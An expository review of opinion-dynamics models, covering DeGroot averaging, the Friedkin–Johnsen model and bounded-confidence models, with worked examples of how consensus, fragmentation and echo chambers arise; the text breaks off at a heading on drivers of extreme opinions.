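# Echo chambers and polarisation in opinion-dynamics models: how they arise, how they are measured, and whether language-model agents reproduce them

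## What do opinion-dynamics models contain, and what do they call polarisation and an echo chamber?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change when they hear the opinions of others, and of the patterns these changes produce across a population. Researchers use small mathematical models of simulated individuals, or agents, each of which holds an opinion and follows a simple rule for revising it. The modeller sets the starting opinions, applies the rule repeatedly, and looks at the opinions that result. The agents may all agree, form clusters of similar opinion, or divide into two camps that hardly hear each other's opinions.

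Social psychologists and statisticians wrote the first of these models between the 1950s and the 1970s. Physicists, computer scientists and control engineers joined them later, and some researchers now use large language models as the agents, so that an opinion can be a piece of text instead of a number. In their long review, *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sort the models by the rule each agent follows and by the large-scale pattern that results. The pattern is often hard to predict from the rule. A rule that seems to describe fairly well how people talk to each other can produce a population unlike any real society, as happened with the very first models.

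### The four parts of a model

Every model needs a scale for opinions, a network, some arrangement for who meets whom, and an update rule.

The opinion scale can have just two values, such as −1 for no and +1 for yes. Surveys often use five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or eleven steps from 0 to 10. Most of the theoretical work discussed here uses a continuous scale, from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. The choice of scale can change the result. Two agents at 0 and 1 on a continuous scale can meet at 0.5, but on a yes-or-no scale, either one copies the other or neither changes. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, describe yes-or-no models in which each agent adopts the majority view among its neighbours, yet different regions of the network can keep different majorities permanently. Some rules also need a neutral point in the middle of the scale,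 because they treat a move from 0.2 to 0.4 differently from a move from −0.2 to 0.

The network records who can influence whom. Agents are its nodes, and a tie from one agent to another means the first hears the second. Ties can be weighted, and they can run in one direction, as when someone follows a celebrity who does not follow back. In the simplest network, everybody hears everybody. Modellers also use random networks, networks with a few very popular agents, and networks with built-in communities.

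Besides the ties between agents, a model specifies which ties agents use at each step. In some models, one agent hears one other at a time and only the listener changes its opinion. In others, a pair meets and both change, or all agents hear all their neighbours and update simultaneously. Starnini and colleagues warn that the order in which pairs meet can change the outcome.

The next component is the update rule, of which three kinds recur. Under assimilation, an agent moves towards the opinion it hears. Under repulsion, which Starnini and colleagues call distancing, it moves away. Under reinforcement, a form of what they call directional updating, it becomes more extreme after hearing someone on its own side of the neutral point. A single observed change may fit more than one rule. For example, if an agent at −0.4 hears −0.2 and moves to −0.5, it may have moved away from the opinion it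 heard (repulsion) or become more negative because that opinion was also negative (reinforcement).

Homophily, the tendency to connect with or listen to similar others, can enter a model at two of these points. A modeller can make similar agents meet more often, or make them more persuasive to each other when they meet. Morini, Cau and colleagues (2024), in *From Perils to Possibilities*, call homophily a basic organising principle and apply the word to shared beliefs, values and demographics, both offline and online. Homophily also has more than one cause. Flache and colleagues point out that schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces bring similar people together without any effort on their part, while psychological research finds that people also like similar others more and seek them out. Either cause could produce the same network of who talks to whom.

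### Repeated averaging and Abelson's puzzle

The oldest update rule is plain averaging. The social psychologist John French proposed a version of it in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), French wanted to measure a person's power within a group, and DeGroot wanted a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates into one; neither set out to describe public opinion.

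In the DeGroot model each agent has a total weight of 1 to divide between itself and the agents it hears. Write w_ij for the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and x_i(t) for the opinion of agent i in round t. The next opinion is the weighted average of the current ones:

x_i(t+1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

For all agents at once, this becomes x(t+1) = Wx(t), where x(t) is the list of opinions and W is the table of weights, with one row per agent and each row adding up to 1. The weights do not change over time.

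Wolitzky (2022) works through an example with three agents in the lecture slides *The DeGroot Learning Model*. Agent 1 gives a third of its weight to each agent, including itself. Agent 2 gives half to itself and half to agent 1. Agent 3 gives three quarters to itself and a quarter to agent 2. Their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0. After one round they are 1/3, 1/2 and 0, and after two rounds 5/18, 5/12 and 1/8. In the long run all three converge to 3/11.

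The three agents agree in the end because of how they are connected, not because of the particular numbers. When chains of influence run from every agent to every other (a strongly connected network), opinions can stop changing only once everyone agrees. If the group had settled at different opinions, at least one of the agents with the lowest opinion would give some weight to someone with a higher one. Its next average would be above its current opinion, so its opinion would change, and the group would not have settled after all.

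This argument depends on the opinions settling, and in unusual cases they do not. In Wolitzky's example, agent 1 listens only to agents 2 and 3, and they listen only to agent 1. Starting from opinions 1, 0, 0, the group moves to 0, 1, 1, then back to 1, 0, 0, and so on without end, because each side keeps adopting the opinion the other has just held. Opinions cannot cycle this way if the lengths of all the closed loops of influence in the network have no common divisor above 1. In a strongly connected network, one agent giving some weight to its own opinion is enough, because this creates a loop of length 1. Almost any realistic group includes such an agent.

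A weaker condition on the network can also be enough. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that if all agents give their own opinions some weight, the group reaches consensus exactly when at least one agent can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. Consensus fails if the network splits into parts with no influence between them, or if two agents who disagree ignore everyone else.

The weights determine which opinion the group settles on and how long that takes. The final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones, and in the group of three the shares are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. French uses these shares as his measure of power. Agreement can be slow, so a proof of eventual consensus does not rule out long periods of disagreement. Suppose two agents each give 99 per cent of their weight to themselves and 1 per cent to the other. The gap between them shrinks by 2 per cent a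 round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve. They will eventually agree, but an observer who watched for only ten rounds might conclude that they never would.

The psychologist Robert Abelson studied a continuous-time version of the model and also found that everybody came to agree unless the network consisted of unconnected parts. Yet field studies of American communities had often found opinion on a local controversy split into two opposed blocs. In 1964 Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" of those studies, meaning a distribution with two peaks. The political scientist Robert Axelrod raised much the same question in 1997 when he asked why cultural differences last if influence makes people more alike.

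The averaging model is partly right about the world. Flache and colleagues remark that many groups agree on a great many issues, which people overlook because nobody argues about those issues any more. But the model cannot account for issues on which disagreement persists.

Disagreement is surprisingly hard to preserve in averaging models, even when agents become less open to influence over time. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows this with two agents, the first of whom never changes its opinion. The second gives the first a weight that falls with time. If that weight is 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, the second agent still converges slowly to the first agent's opinion. If the weight is 1/t², it falls fast enough that the second agent stops halfway. Mild homophily also fails to preserve disagreement, because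 opinions converge as long as agents keep giving some steady weight, however small, to people unlike themselves. A modeller who wants lasting disagreement has to cut off influence, for instance beyond a certain difference of opinion (the confidence bound), or add another force that counteracts it.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen chose another force. In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, introduced, agents never quite let go of the opinion they started with. Let g_i, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of agent i's attachment to its initial opinion. Then

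x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1 − g_i) [w_i1 x_1(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)]

With g_i = 0 for everybody this is the DeGroot model again. An agent with g_i = 1 never moves.

For example, two agents might start with opinions 0 and 1 and, in each round, move to the average of their own initial opinion and the other's current opinion. Both move to 1/2 in the first round, but they separate again because each still gives half its weight to its initial opinion. They hold 1/4 and 3/4 after the second round and 3/8 and 5/8 after the third. The swings shrink, and the opinions converge to 1/3 and 2/3, the only values at which the first opinion equals half of the second and the second equals 1/2 plus half of the first. If the agents had averaged their current opinions with equal weights, as in the DeGroot model, both would have stayed at 1/2.

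More generally, if the network is strongly connected and at least one agent has some attachment to its initial opinion, each opinion converges to a weighted average of the initial opinions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the formula for the weights. In the example, the first agent's final opinion is two thirds of its own initial opinion plus one third of the other's. Because an average lies within the range of the numbers averaged, no opinion ever leaves the group's initial range.

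*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) explains agents' attachment to their initial opinions by treating the initial opinion as a private belief and the changing one as what the agent says in public. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) instead treats the model as a game in which each agent incurs one penalty for departing from its internal opinion and another for differing from its neighbours, and picks the opinion that minimises its total penalty. Repeated Friedkin–Johnsen averaging leads to the point where no agent can reduce its penalty by changing only its own opinion.

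That point is not the best one for the group. If the costs are squared distances, the two agents' total cost is 4/9 at 1/3 and 2/3, but would be only 2/5 at 2/5 and 3/5. Neither agent has a reason to move that much closer, because part of the benefit would go to the other. So agents in this model end up somewhat further apart than is best for the group. *Agent-based Modeling* reports a result that the total cost is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible one when influence runs equally in both directions. When influence can run one way only, there is no such limit.

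Lasting disagreement needs at least two attached agents. If a strongly connected network has only one, everyone else drifts to that agent's initial opinion. If it has more than one, the group reaches consensus only if the attached agents started with the same opinion. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen's later work in which four people begin at 25, 25, 75 and 85. All four are attached to their initial opinions to different degrees, the third completely. They finish at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. With the same weights but no attachment, everyone would have ended at 75, because the third person gives no weight to the others' opinions.

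The model so far explains how people can go on disagreeing, but Abelson had asked about two peaks. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, argues that the model can also produce two peaks on a fixed and connected network. He simulated 1,000 agents whose initial opinions formed a bell curve, and varied which agents were stubborn, meaning attached to their opinions. Two peaks appeared when the agents near the middle were stubborn and those in the tails were open to influence, but not when the stubborn agents were at both extremes.

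Each agent in that simulation hears from about a fifth of the population, so the average opinion it hears is close to the population average. Agents in the middle stay where they are. Those far from the centre move a long way towards it, those at moderate distances move a little, and many of them end up at similar points on either side. The resulting peaks lie inside the tails of the original distribution. Opinions have drawn closer together, with a dip in the middle, rather than forming two camps that move apart. Friedkin also acknowledges that social psychology has no reliable account of when people in the middle would be more stubborn than others.

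Flache and colleagues argue that stubbornness does not fully explain persistent disagreement. They note that social influence still greatly reduces the variety of opinions in these models, and that some variety survives only because the modeller ties agents to their starting opinions. The models also do not explain growing division, since opinions cannot leave their initial range. This objection seems right, though Friedkin and Johnsen did not need to explain growing division to show that influence and disagreement can coexist. Their model preserves initial differences, but other update rules are needed to explain where those differences came from and how they could widen.

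### Consensus, fragmentation, polarisation, segregation, echo chambers

The word "disagreement" has been enough so far, but richer models produce outcomes that need more precise terms. The table gives five, each with an example of eight agents with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All agents hold the same or nearly the same opinion | All eight at 0.7 |
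| Fragmentation | Opinions form two or more clusters, however far apart | Three at 0.3, three at 0.5, two at 0.7 |
| Polarisation | Two large camps stand far apart on the scale | Four at 0, four at 1 |
| Segregation | The network has groups with many ties inside and few between, whatever the opinions | Two groups of four; all members of a group hear each other, and a single tie joins the groups |
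| Echo chamber | Agents in a part of the network mostly hear opinions like their own | The same two groups, with everyone in one at 0 and everyone in the other at 1 |

Consensus, fragmentation and polarisation describe only opinions, so an anonymous survey could detect them. Segregation describes only the ties between agents. Identifying an echo chamber requires knowing who is tied to whom and which opinion each agent holds.

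Authors use these terms differently, especially polarisation. Hegselmann and Krause treat consensus and polarisation as two special cases of fragmentation, with consensus as the case of a single cluster. Social psychologists use "group polarization" to mean that a group that already leans one way becomes more extreme through discussion. All eight agents might move from around 0.7 to 0.95, for example, which would be an extreme consensus in the table's terms. Flache and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling the two-camp state "bi-polarization". Political scientists also study affective polarisation, the dislike of people who support the other party, which may grow even when opinions on the issues don't change. Measuring polarisation in the two-camp sense still requires deciding how far apart the camps must be, and whether two loose camps are more or less polarised than two tight camps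 that are closer together.

"Echo chamber" also has more than one meaning. Starnini and colleagues look for a strong correlation between an agent's opinion and the average opinion of those it hears. Morini and colleagues reserve the term for groups whose members know about opposing views and discredit them. They call a group that merely doesn't hear the other side an "epistemic bubble", which is easier to leave. The basic models represent only who hears whom and with what effect, and can't represent this kind of distrust, so an echo chamber in the table's sense may be either kind of group.

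A segregated network does not prove that there are echo chambers, though people often take it as proof. In the eight-agent example, the two groups and all thirteen ties can stay the same, with twelve ties inside the groups and one between them, while the four agents at 0 and four at 1 are rearranged so that each group has two of each. The network is as segregated as before, and the opinions are as polarised. But each agent now hears one member of its group who agrees with it and two who do not, so no agent mostly hears opinions like its own.

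The two arrangements also behave differently once the agents interact. Suppose every agent uses the DeGroot rule, giving equal weight to itself and to each agent it hears, and the tie between the groups joins an agent at 0 to an agent at 1. When the groups are mixed, one round brings six agents to 0.5 and leaves the two joined by the tie at 0.4 and 0.6. When the groups are echo chambers, the six agents without a tie to the other side do not move in the first round, because they hear only agents who share their opinion. After ten rounds, those six are still at about 0.28 and 0.72. Both populations are converging on 0.5, as they must on a connected network.

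## Why does listening only to similar opinions split a population?

Repeated averaging brings a connected group together because agents can influence each other however much they disagree. In bounded-confidence models, an agent is influenced only by opinions within a confidence bound, ε, of its own. Agents still move only towards the opinions that influence them, and they have no hostility or preference for extreme opinions. Even so, an even spread of opinion can split into clusters that no longer influence each other.

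### Two versions of the rule

Hegselmann and Krause studied a version that Krause had introduced in 1997. All agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of every opinion within its bound, its own included:

x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over all agents j with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

This is the DeGroot rule with weights that change every round. An agent with four agents in range, including itself, gives each a weight of one quarter. Because the weights depend on the opinions, an initially connected network of influence may become disconnected.

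Suppose five agents hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and each listens only to agents whose opinions are within ε = 0.25 of its own. The first two both move to their average, 0.1, and the last two both move to 0.9. The middle agent stays at 0.5 because its nearest neighbours are 0.3 away. After one step there are three camps, each 0.4 from the next, which is too far for any agent to influence another camp, so opinions stop changing.

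With ε = 0.35 the same five agents reach consensus:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 cannot hear the middle agent at first, but agent 2 can. Agent 2 moves inwards and draws agent 1 after it, until agent 1 is close enough to hear the middle agent. Agent 4 does the same for agent 5. The two sides do not hear each other until the last step, so the agents in between bring them together.

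The other version came out of a project on how European farmers take up environmentally friendly practices. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, let agents meet in random pairs. If two agents with opinions x and x′ differ by less than ε, both move towards each other by a share μ of the gap, where μ is at most 1/2:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

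If two agents' opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. When agents at 0.2 and 0.4 are close enough to interact, both move to 0.3 if μ = 1/2, or to 0.22 and 0.38 if μ = 0.1. The paper suggests that people may not bother to discuss a subject with someone whose view is too far from their own, because of poor understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, also interprets ε as an agent's uncertainty about its own view. This pairwise version is usually called the Deffuant–Weisbuch model.

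The two rules can give opposite results for the same five agents. Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with ε = 0.35 and μ = 1/2, the first meeting that changes any opinion splits the group permanently. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.5 meet first, both move to 0.35, and the agent at 0.8 is then out of their range. If the agents at 0 and 0.2 meet first, both move to 0.1, and the agent at 0.5 is out of their range. The only other pairs close enough to interact are mirror images of these two. Under simultaneous averaging, the middle agent hears both sides at once and stays between them, whereas in pairwise meetings it hears one side at a time and can move out of range of the other.

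### How an unbroken range of opinions cracks

Agents who start too far apart predictably stay apart, but a group may also split when its opinions start as a chain, with every neighbouring pair within ε. Hegselmann and Krause report that, under their rule, such a chain always ends in consensus with up to four agents but may not with five.

Suppose ε = 0.3 and the agents start at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. No two neighbouring agents are more than 0.3 apart. But the third agent hears one agent on its left and two on its right, so it moves up to 0.675, while the second hears one on each side and stays at 0.3. The gap between them grows to 0.375, which is wider than ε, and the group ends as a pair at 0.225 and a trio at about 0.76.

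A split like this is permanent under the rule. Averaging does not change the order of the agents, and once the gap between two neighbours exceeds ε, agents on opposite sides of it ignore each other. The highest agent in the lower group then cannot move up, and the lowest agent in the upper group cannot move down.

In that example a crowd at 0.9 was there from the start, but an evenly spread population can also split, because it has edges. Hegselmann and Krause follow 50 evenly spaced opinions with ε = 0.2. Agents near 0 and 1 hear opinions on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. Each bunch then attracts agents within ε of it from the less crowded regions. Agents a little above the centre drift upwards and agents a little below it drift downwards, until in the sixth period the gap between them exceeds ε and the two sides stop influencing each other. If the starting opinions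 are random, chance bunches inside the range add further places where the population can split.

For the pairwise model with a very small bound, Weisbuch and colleagues give an equation for the density of opinions, ρ(x), meaning how many agents hold opinions near x:

∂ρ/∂t = −(ε³/2) μ(1 − μ) ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

The equation for the density of opinions resembles the one for a drop of ink spreading evenly through water, but with the sign reversed. Agents move from thinly populated regions to crowded ones, so small bumps in the density grow into narrow peaks with almost nobody between them.

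### How many clusters form

A wider bound generally means fewer clusters. Hegselmann and Krause started three runs from the same 625 random opinions. The runs ended with 38 different opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at ε = 0.15 and one at ε = 0.25.

Deffuant and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of large clusters in the pairwise model. A large cluster draws in agents from about ε on either side, so it takes up about 2ε of the opinion scale. A scale of length 1 therefore has room for about 1/(2ε) clusters, rounded down, which gives five for ε = 0.1, two for ε = 0.2 and one for ε = 0.3. Simulations broadly agree, although the count varies between random runs when ε is close to a value where the predicted number changes.

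Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, replaced the individual agents with a density, which amounts to assuming an endless population. They fixed the confidence bound at 1, let opinions run from −Δ to Δ, and set μ = 1/2. Only the ratio of the bound to the length of the scale matters, so their results carry over to a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 1/(2Δ). Their equation for the density P(x,t) is

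∂P(x,t)/∂t = ∬ P(x₁,t) P(x₂,t) [δ(x − (x₁+x₂)/2) − δ(x − x₁)] dx₁ dx₂

where the integral covers all pairs less than 1 apart. The symbol δ picks out one exact opinion. The first δ term adds agents at x whenever two agents with x as their midpoint meet. The second removes agents who were at x before meeting someone else.

The authors solved this numerically for many values of Δ, starting each time from a uniform distribution. The clusters change at definite points, called bifurcations, and in a fixed order. A pair of tiny clusters appears, then the central cluster splits into two large ones, and then a new central cluster appears, tiny at first. On the scale from 0 to 1, the first round goes like this:

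| Confidence bound | Large clusters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | One, in the centre | None |
| 0.267 to 0.5 | One, in the centre | Two tiny ones near 0 and 1 |
| 0.222 to 0.267 | Two | Two tiny ones near 0 and 1 |
| 0.152 to 0.222 | Two | Two tiny ones near 0 and 1, and a central one that grows from tiny to large as ε falls |

The sequence then starts again, and it appears to repeat each time Δ grows by about 2.155. Large clusters end up about 2.155ε apart, close to the 2ε in the rule of thumb. Between each neighbouring pair is a tiny cluster, just too far from both to interact with them, that holds several thousand times fewer agents than they do.

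Tiny clusters form at the edges because the main group contracts before it has drawn in all the agents there. Suppose ε is slightly below 1/2, so that Δ is 1 plus a small amount s. Agents in a strip of width s at each edge are too far from the centre of the scale to interact with agents there, but they can interact with agents on their own side of it. These interactions draw edge agents inwards at first, and the number left in the strip falls like s·e^(−t). The main group also contracts towards the centre, and its width falls like e^(−t/2). Once that width is about as small as s, the remaining edge agents have nobody left within reach. By then e^(−t) is about s², so roughly s³ of them remain, and halving s shrinks an edge cluster to about an eighth of its size.

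### How wide must the bound be for consensus?

Published consensus thresholds for the pairwise model look contradictory. Weisbuch and colleagues found a single cluster in their simulations when ε was above 0.3. Fortunato puts the threshold at 1/2 in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*.

Most of the difference comes from how the tiny clusters at the edges are counted. Deffuant and colleagues noticed small groups near 0 and 1, which they called "wings", and left them out of their cluster counts. Fortunato counted a run as consensus only if every agent ended in the same cluster. Between 0.267 and 0.5, one large cluster forms and a few agents are left outside it, so both descriptions are true. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, also sets the minor clusters aside when he locates the consensus transition. The small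 remaining difference, between 0.267 and 0.3, is about what one would expect from finite simulations, where the transition is gradual.

It is less clear how many agents are left out. Deffuant and colleagues put the wings at a few per cent of the population. In the density equation each edge cluster is much smaller, below 0.3 per cent at ε = 0.3. Near ε = 1/2 the equation fits the simulations well. If the s³ law held with a constant of exactly 1, each edge cluster in a population of 10,000 would have about three agents at ε = 0.46 and less than one at 0.48. In Fortunato's runs with 10,000 agents who can all meet, complete consensus almost never occurs up to about 0.46, becomes rapidly more common after that, and always occurs above 0.5.

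Fortunato also explains why the threshold should be 1/2. The agents nearest 0 interact with opinions up to ε, so they should gather at about ε/2, and those nearest 1 at about 1 − ε/2. These clusters are about 1 − ε apart. When ε is above 1/2, that distance is less than ε, so the clusters merge at the centre. Every opinion is then within ε of the merged cluster, which eventually absorbs everyone. The argument does not depend on who is connected to whom, and his simulations gave the same threshold when everyone could meet everyone, on a square grid, on random networks and on networks with a few highly connected agents. He did not regard the argument as a proof, but Lorenz reports that a proof followed later.

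The threshold for complete consensus does not depend on μ. Deffuant and colleagues found that μ mainly changes how long the process takes and how much final opinions vary between runs. With μ = 1/2, an agent that starts roughly midway between two future clusters may end up in either, depending on whom it meets. With μ = 0.05, agents almost always join the nearer one. Lorenz adds that a smaller μ shrinks the minor clusters. In a very small group, μ can matter a great deal. When the agents at 0.2 and 0.5 in the five-agent example meet with μ = 0.1, they move only to 0.23 and 0.47, so the second agent is still close enough to interact with the one at 0.8.

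Agents who average simultaneously need a much smaller confidence bound to reach consensus when they hear many others. In Fortunato's companion paper, *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, the threshold lies between 0.195 and 0.202 if everyone hears everyone. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, it is again 1/2. Fortunato conjectures that in very large populations the threshold can only be about 0.2, if the average number of neighbours keeps growing with the population, or 1/2, if that number levels off.

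He tested the idea on random networks of different sizes, keeping the probability of a tie between any two agents at 0.002. With 1,000 agents, or about two neighbours each, the threshold was close to 1/2. With 50,000 agents, or about a hundred neighbours each, it fell to around 0.2. The five-agent example suggests why. A middle agent with a hundred neighbours hears a fair sample of both sides and stays between them, but one with two may hear only one side, as in a pairwise meeting.

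The conjecture is based on simulations, and one network does not fit it neatly. When all the other agents are connected only to a central agent, and the central agent updates first, the probability of consensus rises linearly from 0 at ε = 1/2 to 1 at ε = 2/3. Fortunato can keep 1/2 as the threshold only by defining it as the point where consensus becomes possible rather than certain.

### When a wider bound breaks a consensus

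A wider bound generally favours agreement, but there are exceptions. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, showed that as ε falls, consensus can give way to two camps and then return at a still smaller ε. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writes that he and Krause completely overlooked this feature in 2002, when their averaged results suggested smooth changes. He calls the real transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic".

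Widening the confidence bound ε can split a population that would otherwise agree. Suppose five agents start at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. With ε = 0.32, they all agree on about 0.57 after six steps. With ε = 0.36, they split into a pair at 0.225 and a trio at about 0.77. The only difference at the first step is that the agents at 0.6 and 0.95 can now hear each other. With the narrower bound, the agent at 0.6 hears one neighbour on each side and does not move. With the wider one, it also hears a second agent on its right, so it moves to 0.69 and can no longer hear the agent at 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the bound covers that gap and all five agents reach consensus again.

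In a large population, a few agents in the middle can also bring about consensus at a small bound. Suppose ε = 0.3, with 100 agents at 0.3, 100 at 0.7 and one at 0.5. The two camps are 0.4 apart, too far to influence each other directly, but each exchanges influence with the middle agent. At each step, this moves each camp about a hundredth of its remaining distance towards the middle agent. After 29 steps the camps are less than 0.3 apart, and one step later everyone is at 0.5. When consensus depends on so few agents, the process can be extremely slow. The longest run behind Lorenz's diagram of the model took 21,431 steps, and a simulation that stopped too early would record two stable camps.

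Hegselmann's new method lists every value of ε at which anything changes for a given set of starting opinions. He runs the model with some ε and finds the smallest distance at which one agent ignored another at any point in the run. Raising ε to anything below that distance changes nothing, so that distance is the next value to try. For the first example, with agents at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, this gives twelve values, from 0.2 to 1. Only two change the number of camps, which falls from five to three at 0.2 and from three to one at 0.3. The others change only the path the opinions follow and, usually, how long agreement takes.

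This list is always finite, as Molignini (2025) sets out to prove in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*. For a given number of agents, there is an upper limit on how many steps the model can take, and finitely many patterns of who hears whom are possible at each step, so the number of possible histories is finite. Molignini's argument instead relies on the values increasing and never exceeding 1, which is not enough by itself because infinitely many increasing values can fit below 1.

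The method requires exact fractions, because a rounding error can decide whether one agent hears another. At ε = 0.3, the agents at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 should reach consensus in six steps. But computers usually store decimals in binary with small errors, so in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.5 − 0.2 comes out as 0.3, while 0.8 − 0.5 comes out slightly larger. An ordinary program therefore lets the middle agent hear its left neighbour but not its right one, and ends with two camps, at about 0.23 and 0.9.

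Results for densities are sensitive in a similar way. To compute them, researchers divide the opinion scale into many small bins. Lorenz notes that consensus is easier with an odd number of bins, because a single middle bin can only move as a whole, while an even number leaves two central bins that can separate. This may partly explain why his threshold for the Hegselmann–Krause model is 0.19, while an earlier calculation with 1,000 bins gave 0.22. Deffuant, in *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model*, confirms that the pattern of clusters depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, and finds complex transitions once the starting distribution contains a little noise.

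Despite these irregularities, the broad pattern holds when results are averaged over many random starts. But the irregularities make a single run, or a comparison of two nearby values of ε, weak evidence about the effect of a wider bound.

### Open minds, narrow minds and extremists

So far, all agents have had the same bound. If their bounds differ, one agent may listen to another that doesn't listen back. Weisbuch and colleagues mixed 192 agents with a bound of 0.2 and eight with a bound of 0.4. Two large clusters formed at first, as expected with a narrow-minded majority. The eight open-minded agents kept moving between the clusters, and narrow-minded agents who met them on the way shifted slightly towards the middle. Eventually the two clusters were close enough to merge, which took an average of 60 meetings per agent.

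A few open-minded people cannot always bring separate camps together. For example, two narrow-minded camps of equal size might hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8, with bounds of 0.2, while one agent at 0.5 has a bound of 0.4. Under simultaneous averaging, the middle agent hears both camps and stays at 0.5, but neither camp hears it. Lorenz describes this outcome as "sitting between the chairs". *Reducing Opinion Echo-Chambers by Intelligent Placement of Moderate-Minded Agents* (Jana, Roy Choudhury and Ganguly, 2023) finds in Hegselmann–Krause simulations that the number of separate clusters depends on the closed-minded agents, and that adding open-minded ones does not reduce it. The paper proposes adding agents of intermediate openness at chosen places and times. A mixture of bounds can sometimes produce consensus in this model too, so the finding is not a general rule.

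One-way influence also gives extremists an advantage. In the basic pairwise model, both agents move by the same amount in opposite directions, so the population's average opinion never changes. But if an agent at 0.6 with a bound of 0.5 meets an extremist at 1 with a bound of 0.1, and μ = 1/2, the first agent moves to 0.8 and the extremist stays at 1. This raises the average, and later meetings won't necessarily lower it again.

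Lorenz reviews simulations in which a few narrow-minded agents start at both ends of the scale, with open-minded agents in between. The narrow-minded agents keep their opinions. Depending on how open-minded the others are, they may form a cluster in the centre, divide between the two ends, or move together to one end, even though the population had no initial leaning in that direction. On networks made mostly of local ties, the move to one end happened only when enough of the ties were random.

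A similar drift can occur without any extremists. Hegselmann and Krause gave all their agents a wider bound on the right than on the left. Any consensus that formed moved to the right. When the left bound was only a small fraction of the right bound, a large camp formed near the right end of the opinion range.

Bounds may also shrink over time, for example if people become more certain after each discussion. Weisbuch and colleagues started 1,000 agents with a bound of 0.5, wide enough to produce one main cluster if it had stayed constant. In the run they show, most agents ended near 0.42 and 0.60, with many stragglers elsewhere. Opinions had begun to converge, but the bounds shrank too fast for the last gap to close, which left the population split into groups that hardly disagreed.

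### What noise does to the clusters

A split is permanent only if agents follow the rule exactly. If an agent sometimes changes its opinion for unrelated reasons, it can land in the gap between two camps. Like the single agent between two groups of 100, it can then cause the camps to merge if it is within reach of both and stays there long enough. Random changes can therefore make a split temporary, though it may still last a very long time if the gap is wide or the noise is weak.

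Noise can also keep a population apart. An agent moved far from its cluster may have nobody within its bound and remain alone. Constant noise prevents clusters from becoming perfectly tight, and if the random changes are large and frequent enough, they scatter agents faster than averaging can gather them. Moderate noise is therefore most likely to help agreement. Noise also makes the final cluster counts of noise-free models less useful as predictions, because a noisy population never settles into a final state.

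### Opinions cannot leave their initial range

As in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, averaging keeps every opinion within the group's initial range. Without noise, this holds on any network, even with extremists or asymmetric confidence bounds. The extremists in Lorenz's review start at the ends of the scale and draw others towards them.

In the basic pairwise model, the spread of opinions shrinks in a stronger sense, because the variance falls even while the population is splitting into clusters. Each meeting that changes any opinion reduces the sum of squared distances from the average by 2μ(1 − μ)(x − x′)². The clusters stand out because no agents remain between them, and they are no further apart than the original extremes were.

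Whether the result counts as an echo chamber depends on whether "hearing" an opinion means encountering it or being influenced by it. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) describes each party in a fragmented population as living in its own "echo chamber". This is right if hearing means being influenced, since every agent ends up responding only to opinions identical to its own. But the agents keep their ties, so those in different clusters may still meet and ignore each other. In models where people change their ties, or an algorithm selects what they see, the two sides can also lose contact.

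Starnini and colleagues list bounded confidence under fragmentation rather than polarisation, which seems the better category because the final clusters need only be further apart than ε, and with a small ε there may be dozens of them. Deffuant and colleagues gave agents yes-or-no views on many subjects and let them influence each other only if they already agreed on enough of them. Two opposed camps did not form in this model either. In a case with 14 subjects, pairs of agents ended up disagreeing on about six on average, roughly what one would expect if their views were unrelated.

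A model needs another mechanism, such as repulsion or reinforcement, to produce opposite extremes from moderate starting opinions. If everyone starts between 0.4 and 0.6, no choice of ε will produce one group at 0 and another at 1.

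## What drives opinions to opposite extremes?

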